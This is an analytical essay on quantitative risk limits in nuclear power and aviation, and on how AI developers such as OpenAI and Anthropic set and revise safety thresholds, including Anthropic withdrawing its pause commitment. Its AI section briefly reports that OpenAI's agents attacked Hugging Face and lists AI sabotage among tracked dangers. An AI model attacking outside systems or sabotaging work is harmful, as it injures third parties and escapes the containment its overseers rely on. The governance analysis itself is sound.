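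The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed the evaluation in *Draft Report, "Regulatory Effectiveness of the Station Blackout Rule"* (2000) and agreed that the rule had made plants safer, but warned that some of the benefit was eroding. For instance, some owners left out the time their generators spent under repair when they calculated reliability, even though a generator under repair can't supply power during an outage.

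*Reevaluation of Station Blackout Risk at Nuclear Power Plants* (Eide, Gentillon and colleagues, 2005) updated the analysis with records of power losses from 1986 to 2004. It used the NRC's models of 103 plants and found a lower risk from blackouts than earlier estimates had, partly because the generators were performing better.

The evaluation's main weakness is that the rule covered every plant, so the NRC had no similar plants outside the rule for comparison. The NRC was also judging its own work. Still, if the critics' account of the industry's resistance is right, most owners would not have made these changes soon without a rule.

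The NRC evaluated one other rule in the same way, a 1984 requirement that owners prepare for an emergency in which the control rods fail to shut the reactor down. Raughley and Lanik concluded that the rule had reduced this risk at a reasonable cost, although they noted uncertainties.

### The maintenance rule

The NRC issued its maintenance rule in 1991 and gave owners until 1996 to prepare. They had to identify the equipment that mattered most for safety, set goals for its performance and track whether it met them. A later addition required them to assess the risk before taking equipment out of service. The NRC didn't specify how often to replace a valve or what make of pump to buy.

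PRAs made this sort of rule practical. EPRI cites a study that found 50 to 500 components account for about 90 percent of a plant's CDF, so owners could concentrate on those. Gaertner and colleagues credit the rule with making important equipment more reliable, but they were working for the industry and arguing for this style of regulation. They did not compare the results with what would have happened without the rule.

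The Nuclear Energy Institute's yearly count of unplanned shutdowns provides a crude test of whether the rule helped. Shutdowns fell from 285 in 1988 to 138 in 1996, or about 9 percent a year, before the rule took full effect. They then fell about 24 percent a year, to 80 in 1998. The count was slightly higher in 2004, at 87.

Unexpected shutdowns fell faster around the deadline, as they would if the rule had worked. But several reactors closed or stood idle in 1997 and 1998, and an idle reactor can't shut down unexpectedly. Owners had also known about the rule for five years and may have acted early, which would hide some of its effect. The rule probably added to an improvement already under way, but we can't tell from these figures how much.

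### Profit as a reason to be careful

Owners had a commercial reason to prevent shutdowns, because a reactor that isn't running earns nothing. In 1980 the typical American reactor was able to produce about 63 percent of its maximum output over the year, and by 2000 it could produce 91 percent. Reliable pumps and well-trained operators helped owners sell more electricity and also reduced the chance of an accident.

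Deregulation of electricity markets strengthened this motive. Around 2000, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies, which kept more of the profit when a plant ran well. The economist Catherine Hausman compared reactors that were sold with those that weren't, before and after the sales. She found that safety did not deteriorate after a sale and improved on some measures, although some people had feared that the new owners would neglect it.

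Hausman's findings are some of the best evidence that the profit motive improved safety, or at least did not harm it. But the safety rules stayed in place throughout, as they did during airline deregulation. Hausman also measured incidents rather than meltdowns, and a company may take great care to avoid small failures that interrupt production while neglecting a backup system it expects never to use.

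### Whether the safety goals mattered

The 1986 safety goals probably caused little of the fall directly, because they were not binding on individual plants and were too easy to meet. EPRI's 2001 paper used NRC studies from around 1990 to estimate the yearly risk of prompt death from a reactor accident for people living within a mile of a plant. The highest estimate was 0.004 per 100,000, about a ninth of the level the goals allowed. The highest estimate for fatal cancer was about one fifty-fifth of the level allowed.

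The benchmark of 1 in 10,000 for core damage was more demanding, but the average plant was already close to it in 1992. Although the benchmark may have put some pressure on the operators of a few plants above it, it can't explain why the average kept falling to a fifth of the benchmark or less.

The goals may have had an indirect effect, because they gave the NRC a way to judge whether a new requirement was worthwhile. They can't have prompted the NRC's work on blackouts, which began at least six years before the agency adopted the goals.

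Low risk estimates also help owners who want to relax a requirement. Under NRC guidance from 1998, an owner can argue that the change would add very little to CDF, and a plant with a low CDF has more room for such changes. This gives owners a reason to make their plants safer and to revise their estimates downward.

### Wellock and the sceptics

In *Safe Enough?*, Thomas Wellock, the NRC's official historian, gives the most favourable account of this history. He describes an industry that expanded before anyone understood its risks, and regulators who made many mistakes. He says safety gradually improved, largely because people learned to quantify risk.

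The early history supports his account. In 1971, government staff estimated the chance of a major core damage accident at 1 in 100 million per reactor-year. Four years later, the first large probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) put it at about 1 in 20,000, some 5,000 times as high. PRA showed that the danger was much greater than officials had assumed, and later studies showed owners where to look for it. The drop in estimated risk after the first plant examinations also fits his account well.

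A sceptic would say that reactors were bound to improve as operators gained experience, and that the improvement has been wrongly credited to PRA. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, go further and argue that the calculations are biased low because CDF can't account for links between the event that starts an accident and the systems meant to stop it. The example with two generators has this flaw, because it assumes that they are as reliable in a hurricane as on a calm day. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that the plants' studies cover only the reactor core, and not the spent fuel in storage pools, which is also dangerous.

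If the models miss some accidents altogether, the real percentage improvement is smaller than the calculated one. Suppose calculated CDF falls from 10 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, but the models have always missed accidents with a combined chance of 5 in 100,000. The true risk then falls by about half, from 15 to 7 in 100,000, rather than by the calculated 80%.

Siu and colleagues accept that the uncertainties are large. In most of the older studies they reviewed, the top of the plausible range for a plant's CDF was at least about ten times the bottom. They also say that comparing two versions of the same model is more reliable than trusting either result alone, because both versions share many errors. Wellock's account and the sceptical one can therefore both be partly right, since PRAs may have helped owners find real weaknesses while giving a poor estimate of the total risk.

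### The share due to imposed standards

The station blackout rule is the only standard with a measured effect large enough to compare with the whole fall. Average core damage frequency from internal events fell from about 10 in 100,000 in 1992 to 2 in 100,000 in 2005, a drop of 8 in 100,000. The NRC credits the rule with a drop of 3.2 in 100,000, but owners made some of the changes before 1992, so the 1992–2005 drop doesn't include all of that improvement.

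- If the whole effect came after 1992, the rule explains 3.2 ÷ 8, or 40 percent of the fall.
- If the whole effect came before 1992, the fall since 1988 was 8 + 3.2 = 11.2, and the rule explains 29 percent of it.

Any other improvements between 1988 and 1992 would make the share smaller, as would a lower estimate of the rule's effect. When the commissioners asked about the rule's cost in 1997, they put the average reduction at 2 in 100,000 (NRC 1997). With that figure, the same calculation gives a share of 20 to 25 percent.

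Counting the maintenance rule and the 1984 rule would raise the share due to binding standards somewhat, while excluding any generators that owners would have bought anyway would lower it. A reasonable estimate is that binding standards caused about a third of the calculated fall in risk from internal events, though a share from a fifth to a half is defensible. Including the examinations that the NRC asked for could bring the share above half. No comparable estimate exists for fires and earthquakes.

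These shares don't include the effect of earlier standards. Analysts estimate CDF by assuming that a plant complies with every regulation, so it measures only the risk that remains after compliance. In the 1970s, regulators set such strict criteria for emergency cooling that some designers changed their fuel and one utility closed a plant. Rules like these helped determine how safe reactors were before the first plant examination.

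The estimate is most reliable for blackouts because the NRC had stated in advance how much risk the rule should remove. The advisory committee pointed out that otherwise nobody could have tested whether the rule met expectations.

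## Whether a very small risk limit can be checked

No manufacturer can fly a new airliner for long enough to show that its systems meet a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, so it has to rely on calculation. If regulators tighten the limit, the manufacturer can make the aircraft safer or change only the calculation.

### How long a test would take

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). A tester needs to run it for so long that a system no better than the limit would almost certainly have failed. For a level of confidence C, such a system must have a chance of only 1 − C of getting through the test:

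e^(−λT) = 1 − C

T = −ln(1 − C) ÷ λ

To show with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below one in a billion per hour, a system must run without failure for T = −ln(0.05)/10⁻⁹, or about 3 billion hours. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years to log that many. If one failure occurred, the total required would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

| Limit | Failure-free experience needed | Time needed |
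|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 per flight-hour | 300,000 hours | 5 weeks for 1,000 aircraft |
| 1 in 10 million per flight-hour | 30 million hours | 10 years for 1,000 aircraft |
| 1 in a billion per flight-hour | 3 billion hours | 1,000 years for 1,000 aircraft |
| 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | 30,000 reactor-years | 75 years for 400 reactors |
| 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year | 300,000 reactor-years | 750 years for 400 reactors |

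Two papers from 1993 applied this reasoning to software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running continuously, the first failure would take 114 years to appear on average. They also asked whether engineers could reach that failure rate sooner by fixing bugs as they found them. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to under 0.1 percent over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear.

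Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that someone who starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for a billion hours without failing should give only even odds of another billion failure-free hours. Anyone who is more confident than that after a short test must have other grounds for confidence. A good record with earlier products adds little. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, the same reasoning leaves a 1 in 12 chance that it will fail next time.

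Computers have since made some tests much faster. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) describes a simple set-up that ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. At that speed, one core could run the 4.61 million failure-free tests needed to show, with 99 percent confidence, a failure rate of at most one in a million in about four hours. For a flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second, showing a rate of at most one failure in a billion hours would take about 108 trillion tests, or more than 10,000 years on one core. Ten thousand cores could finish in about a year, but the result would be worth little unless the tests resembled real flights and the testers could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones.

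A limit can be reasonable even if nobody can test it. Littlewood and Strigini note that, at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of suffering a given failure over 30 years. Because an airliner has many critical systems, this limit is not too strict for each one.

### What regulators use instead

The FAA accepts a calculation that meets the limit as evidence of safety, but not necessarily as enough evidence. It also relies on the following:

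- **Single failures.** No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely it is.
- **Redundancy.** Critical systems have backups, and designers keep them apart so that one fire or leak can't disable them all.
- **Development rules.** For complex systems and software, engineers must show that their requirements are complete and that the finished system meets them. The checks are stricter where a fault would be more dangerous.
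- **Service records.** A manufacturer can point to similar equipment that already flies safely, which is the kind of evidence Downer considers most important.

Engineers arrive at very small failure rates by multiplying the failure rates of a system and its backup, which works only if the two fail independently. Downer describes how they failed together on the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. A guidance computer produced a number too large for it to handle and shut down. Its backup was identical, so it shut down for the same reason milliseconds later, and the rocket broke up.

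Writing two different programs for the same job reduces risk less than it would if they failed independently, because both tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Engineers would have to test the programs as a pair to measure how often they fail together, and at such low failure rates that again takes far too long.

Software is the weakest part of the calculation because the one-in-a-billion limit excludes software faults, for which regulators rely on development rules. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that regulators demanded a very low failure rate, admitted that nobody could prove it had been met, and then accepted another, inadequate method.

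The safety record is better than that criticism might suggest. According to *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to build a system to its specification. The paper traces the failures to the earlier stage, when engineers decide what the system must do and what could go wrong. Development rules therefore seem to work well for the part of the job they cover.

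### How the number affects designs

Engineers can use an untestable limit to set narrower targets that people can test, as the FAA's treatment of hidden failures shows. A backup valve may fail without anyone noticing, leaving the aircraft with no backup. Designers must eliminate such failures where they can. Where they can't, one accepted approach is to keep the chance that the part has already failed below about 1 in 1,000. If the valve fails on average once in 100,000 hours, the airline has to check it about every 100 hours.

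Suppose one more failure would then destroy the aircraft. The risk stays within one in a billion per hour only if that second failure happens no more than about once in a million hours, because 1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 is one in a billion. By the formula above, confirming a rate of one in a million takes 3 million failure-free hours, which a thousand aircraft fly in a year. Mechanics can also confirm that they check the valve on time. The engineers still have to assume that the two failures are independent, but they have a specific reason to add a warning light or shorten the interval between checks.

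The FAA doesn't use a numerical risk limit where it can't define the situation well enough to calculate the risk. For example, passengers might need to evacuate an aircraft in so many different circumstances that the agency requires particular features or reliability tests for escape equipment.

There is little direct evidence that the one-in-a-billion limit has changed particular designs, partly because manufacturers rarely publish the designs they rejected. The American reactor owners who found weak pump seals provide better evidence that risk calculations lead to safer equipment, but they were looking for weaknesses rather than trying to meet a binding limit. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends keeping the number of interacting parts low so that engineers can analyse a system's reliability accurately. A strict limit could encourage such simplicity.

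A very small risk limit can also encourage a worse solution. Downer says manufacturers often have pilots manage backups to avoid having to prove that an automatic device is almost perfectly reliable. This makes the paperwork easier, but the aircraft is less safe if the pilots do the job worse than the device would have.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's safety analysis of the 737 MAX depended heavily on assumptions about what pilots would do. MCAS, the feature involved in the crashes of 2018 and 2019, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

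Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure, two steps below "catastrophic" on the FAA's scale. The FAA allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight-hours, so a fleet that flies a million hours could have about ten. The limit for a given catastrophic failure over the same hours is a 1 in 1,000 chance. The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe also did not apply, because Boeing had not classified this failure as catastrophic.

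The classification assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. The two crews who faced the failure in service had to handle several warnings at once while MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Bloomfield and Rushby call the crashes a "typical (but egregious)" case of engineers failing to deal with a hazard, here a fault in one sensor.

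A more accurate estimate of the sensor's failure rate would not have corrected this mistake. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, the rules would have prohibited a design that depended on one sensor, however reliable.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Following an instruction in the Act, the FAA told manufacturers in its 2024 guidance to clearly document certain failures and how long pilots would take to respond. Manufacturers should check that pilots will notice a warning and can act in time. They should also consider what would happen if pilots acted late or did nothing, and change the system if necessary.

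The FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of a pilot's mistake. If specialists conclude that pilots will recognise a problem and can handle it without too much work, the manufacturer may assume in its analysis that they do. An important part of the result therefore still depends on judgment, but the manufacturer must now write down more of that judgment so the FAA can challenge it.

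### Japanese and American reactors

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator required plant owners to publish a new probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) every five years. *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the results for 11 Japanese reactors with those for 26 American reactors of the same type and generation. The comparison covers only accidents that begin inside the plant while it is running, and leaves out flooding where possible.

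The average core damage frequency (CDF) was about 1 in 400,000 per reactor-year in Japan and 1 in 42,000 in the United States, a ninefold difference. The figures listed for individual American reactors average closer to 1 in 55,000, which would make the difference about sevenfold. Either difference is surprisingly large for such similar reactors. Two of the older Japanese reactors, Takahama 3 and 4, had a lower reported CDF than a newer Japanese design proposed for Texas.

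Narukawa and colleagues checked several possible explanations:

- The American estimates were older on average, but the more recent ones were not clearly lower.
- Japanese owners had installed more emergency equipment after Fukushima. An earlier assessment found that one large addition, a separate emergency facility, cut CDF by about half, which is too little to explain the gap.
- Some Japanese plants switch their emergency cooling to a new water source automatically, so operators can't make a mistake at that step. But some American plants do this too.
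- Japanese analysts used lower failure rates for several important components, such as emergency generators and pumps. For some items the difference was about tenfold.

Narukawa and colleagues concluded that the gap between the American and Japanese estimates comes from a combination of data, equipment and modelling choices, and that people should not read it as a direct measure of how safe the plants are. Part of the gap may reflect a real difference in safety, because power cuts contribute a lot to the American estimates and Japanese plants may lose grid power less often. They didn't rerun the models with the other country's data, so they can't say how much each cause contributes.

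Many Japanese reactors now have higher risk estimates than they did in 2004, even though their owners have added safety equipment since. American estimates mostly fell after the 1990s. The most likely explanation for the Japanese increase is that the earlier estimates were too low. The American risk analyst George Apostolakis has described a "10⁻⁶ culture" in Japan, a reference to one in a million. Narukawa and colleagues warn that if a PRA underestimates the risk, an owner can use the low result to justify leaving the plant as it is.

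### What accidents and near misses imply

The accident record provides a rough check on probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs). *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) counts five core damage accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima. That is about one per 3,000 reactor-years, with a plausible range from one per 10,000 to one per 1,000.

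If every reactor had a CDF of 1 in 100,000, the world should have had 0.15 accidents in that time. The three Fukushima meltdowns had a common cause, so it is fairer to count them as one event. At that CDF, the chance of three or more events would still have been only about 1 in 2,000. At a CDF of 1 in 10,000, the chance would have been about 19 percent. The record therefore rules out 1 in 100,000 as an average for all reactors over the whole period, but it fits 1 in 10,000 reasonably well. It can't show the risk at any particular plant today, because the total includes old designs and plants that owners have since improved.

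Near misses give analysts more data than accidents alone. These events, called precursors, would have led to core damage if something else had also gone wrong. Analysts estimate the probability that each precursor would have led to core damage, add up the probabilities and divide by the number of reactor-years. For example, if 1,000 reactor-years produced ten precursors, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage, the estimated core damage frequency would be 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

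For American plants, this method gives much higher rates than PRAs for the early years and similar rates for recent ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) put the rate for 1969–79 at about 1 in 430 per reactor-year. Wheatley and colleagues found that the rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, and they attribute the fall to changes the NRC required and to learning from the accident. Their estimates for recent years are below 1 in 10,000, and may be as low as 1 in 100,000 at plants with the best safety systems and the least exposure to hazards such as earthquakes.

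This agreement is reassuring but not an independent test. Analysts use PRA models to estimate how close each precursor came to disaster, so an error in the models can affect both figures. Wheatley and colleagues, one of whom works at a Swiss nuclear plant, cite a finding that the NRC's models missed 30 percent of the significant precursors at American plants between 2000 and 2010. The method may also miss rare disasters worse than anything the designers planned for, such as Fukushima.

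### Flattering estimates and exposed assumptions

Some engineers conclude that regulators should stop asking for such numbers. Littlewood and Strigini describe practitioners they respect who think that demanding a probability for design faults wastes resources and is "a dangerous temptation for self-delusion". The company that needs approval usually pays for the analysis, and most of the inputs have a range of defensible values, so an analyst can get a flattering result without lying. If an accident requires five things to go wrong, and the analyst sets each probability 37 percent lower than a colleague would, the final estimate is ten times lower.

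Littlewood and Strigini themselves draw the opposite conclusion, arguing that one benefit of using probabilities is that a calculation may show there is little reason to be confident in a system. Suppose engineers claim a failure rate of 1 in a billion per hour, but there is a 1 percent chance that their argument contains a serious mistake and the true rate is 1 in 100,000. The average of the two rates, weighted by their likelihood, is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times worse than the claim. Almost all the risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong, so the engineers would do better to look for mistakes in it than to refine the claimed rate.

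The Japanese comparison supports both sides. Low risk estimates may have made owners complacent, but outsiders could see that something was odd only because the owners had published their figures. If each owner had only said that its plant was very safe, there would have been nothing to compare. Numbers are most useful when people who don't depend on the result can examine the assumptions behind them. If a company calculates its own risk and shows regulators only the answer, the regulators can check very little.

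Littlewood and Strigini suggest that when the evidence can't show that a system meets a strict limit, the authorities could refuse to allow the system, or set a looser limit at first and openly treat it as a political decision about acceptable risk. They found that regulators were instead making limits stricter. The protection system for Britain's Sizewell B reactor was allowed to fail at most once in every 10 million times the plant needed it. Twenty years later, the requirement for a proposed new British reactor was a hundred times stricter, although engineers had not become correspondingly better at showing that a system met such a requirement.

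## Who sets acceptable AI risk today, and which way it has moved

Unlike aircraft manufacturers, AI developers have no set number that their risk calculations must meet. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. Koessler and colleagues point out that the companies could define these thresholds by what a model can do instead of how likely it is to cause harm, and they increasingly did so. A developer can also revise its own thresholds.

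### How a safety framework works

Developers explain these thresholds in documents called safety frameworks. They are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a developer says that stronger safeguards become necessary. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), from the company that makes ChatGPT, works roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI chooses which dangers to track. There are currently three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. To qualify, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or beyond remedy.
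2. It sets two thresholds for each danger, High and Critical. A model is High for biology if it gives meaningful help to someone with basic training who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.
3. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a request. If the scores are high, experts may follow up with slower studies, such as laboratory trials. OpenAI treats any result as a lower bound, because people later find ways to get more out of a model.
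4. If the model may have crossed a threshold, staff list the ways in which it could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains.
5. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends whether to go ahead. Senior management decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them while it is still in development.

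OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It doesn't state what probability of such harm is acceptable. Its safeguards only have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and its own employees judge whether they do.

A limit on likelihood would replace the word "sufficiently". Suppose a government allowed a new model to add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills thousands. Suppose also that analysts estimated that 50 people a year would try to use the model for such an attack, and that anyone who got its full help would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding.

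- Expected attacks without safeguards: 50 × 1/1,000 = 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years
- Reduction needed to meet the limit: 0.05 ÷ 0.0001 = 500
- Safeguards may therefore fail in at most 1 of every 500 attempts

If the chance of success were really 1 in 100, the safeguards could fail only once in 5,000 attempts. Nobody has reliable figures for inputs like these, so for now Koessler and colleagues would use risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds. But without a limit, an outsider can't judge whether safeguards that fail once in 100 attempts are good enough.

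Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, comes slightly closer to a statement about likelihood. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* covers four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research. Anthropic says that a developer should make a strong argument against each danger. For known weapons, the argument must show that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, but the policy doesn't put a number on "significantly".

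Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on the risk that remains after its safeguards and whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, make the final decision. Outside reviewers may criticise the report publicly but can't stop a release, whereas Britain's HSE can reject a chemical plant's safety case. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers' arguments are adequate.

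The order of the steps in frontier AI is also unusual. In established risk management, an organisation first decides what level of risk is acceptable, then estimates the risk and compares the two. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that emerging frontier AI practices often depart from established methods and may undermine them.

### Thresholds that are hard to recognise

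Developers have struggled to tell when a model has crossed a capability threshold, even though these thresholds are supposed to be easier to check than risk. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time it ended.

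The threshold for automated AI research has been just as difficult. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but said such judgments were becoming more subjective than it would like. One current test is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, probably in part because of automation. If the resources and methods behind AI normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the speed would mean an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), because two years of progress would fit into one.

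Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. In July it added that a model doesn't cross the threshold if AI greatly speeds up research but something else slows it down, so that overall progress stays steady. The company argued that a steady trend may continue, and said it wants the threshold to mark the start of a runaway acceleration. That reason is coherent, but it means AI could contribute a great deal to AI research before the threshold triggered stronger safeguards.

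### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the extra risk a model adds compared with a chosen baseline, such as the models people can already use. Suppose a rival has released a model that will help anyone design a weapon. If your model refuses the same requests, would-be attackers will use the rival's, so your safeguards prevent very little harm and can seem pointless to pay for.

OpenAI's framework has a clause for this situation. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided that it:

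- has rigorously confirmed what the rival did,
- judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk,
- admits publicly that it is making the change, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

These conditions are better than nothing, especially the public admission. But the last one ties OpenAI's standard to the least careful developer with a dangerous model. If every company promised only to stay a little safer than the worst, the worst would in effect set the standard for all. OpenAI's leaders also consider the risk from other companies' models outside this clause, whenever they judge whether safeguards are sufficient.

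The larger problem is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI-assisted disaster is 1 in 1,000, and a release is acceptable if it adds no more than 1 percent to the existing risk. After 20 releases that each add the full 1 percent, the yearly chance has grown by about 22 percent, to 1.22 in 1,000, even though every company followed the rule.

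| Releases | Each may add 1% to the current risk | All together may add 1% to the original risk | Each must be at least as safe as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 905 | 1 in 990 | 1 in 1,000 or lower |
| 20 | 1 in 820 | 1 in 990 | 1 in 1,000 or lower |
| 70 | 1 in 498 | 1 in 990 | 1 in 1,000 or lower |

If five companies each released four models a year, they would reach 20 releases in one year and double the original risk in three and a half years. France prevents this kind of drift by requiring new tramways to be at least as safe as existing ones. A fixed baseline also limits it. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with biological weapons to that of the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic compares help with new weapons to a world with only the best models of 2023. Both companies use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is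 dangerous, but allow a moving baseline when they decide how to respond.

The 1 percent figure is hypothetical, and a new model might reduce risk, for example by helping defenders find security flaws before attackers do. The marginal approach is also sound for a company that wants to know whether its own restraint would prevent a disaster, since that depends on what others will do. But the answer should not be used to decide how much risk society should accept, because every developer can truthfully say that its own contribution is small.

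Anthropic's policy partly accounts for this. If the company believes that the industry as a whole imposes a high risk, and relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must say so. It must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', describe the benefits of continuing, and explain what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors, must both approve the report.

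### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. The promise did not depend on what other companies did. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer contains the promise.

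Anthropic's main argument was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its chance to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic conceded that this situation hadn't yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic gave three further reasons. The test results were too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and away from regulation. And some of the safeguards that future models would need might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting models from theft, which said that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible". The company could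 have formally kept its promise by defining the later safeguards weakly, but said this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when all the competitors with such models can show strong safety measures, in which case Anthropic will delay until it matches them. The hardest case lies between these two, when a less careful competitor is about level with Anthropic. The company said explicitly in April that it may still pause in that case, but it has not committed to doing so.

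Binding rules are meant to solve this competition problem, and Anthropic's reasoning about it is plausible. But the problem was foreseeable in 2023, and an unconditional promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company. A company that will stop only when it is ahead, or when everyone else is careful, offers little protection when competitors are close.

It is less clear whether Anthropic now tolerates more risk in the strict sense, because it hasn't said that it finds a given chance of catastrophe more acceptable. It has concluded that pausing unilaterally would do less good than it once hoped, and it counts its own continued influence as a benefit of going on. By that reasoning, it would be accepting more risk from its own models in exchange for a larger benefit. The commitment is still looser, and outsiders can't easily test the reasoning because it depends on Anthropic's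 estimate of the value of its own presence at the frontier.

### OpenAI's rules after August 2026

OpenAI's 2025 framework had no standard for the safeguards a Critical model would need. In it, OpenAI said it would halt further development of such a model until it had specified those safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had crossed the Critical threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore already had a Critical model when it had to work out what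 such a model required.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2025 clause on rivals' releases still stands.

Its practice has become stricter in the meantime. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, also published on 18 August, the company linked its new safeguards to Astra and to the July incident in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The additional monitoring uses about 20 percent more computing power, as Constantin reported. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes further changes:

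- Models must pass a safety review before they move from research to internal use, and again before release.
- Staff train frontier models without live access to the internet.
- The company now prepares safety cases, and wants stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended.
- It paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own standards.

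These changes are weak evidence that OpenAI has become less tolerant of risk, because it had just learned that its models were more dangerous and its containment less reliable than it had thought. The pauses do show that it was willing to give up time and money for safety, at least when the danger was recent and public.

### Other changes in both directions

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any security incident. Both companies therefore slowed down in the same year that one of them withdrew its promise to do so. Pauses made without a commitment can reduce risk as much as promised ones, but nobody can count on them in advance.

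Smaller revisions have also gone both ways.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic extends the time between full evaluations from three months to six | Looser |
| March 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes | Stricter |
| April 2025 | OpenAI makes AI self-improvement a tracked danger of its own | Stricter |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops covering persuasion in its framework | Looser |
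| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from the thieves its security standard must stop | Looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic activates its stronger safeguards against weapons misuse for the first time | Stricter |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's trust gains the power to request outside reviews of risk reports | Stricter |
| July 2026 | Anthropic guarantees the full risk report to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Looser |

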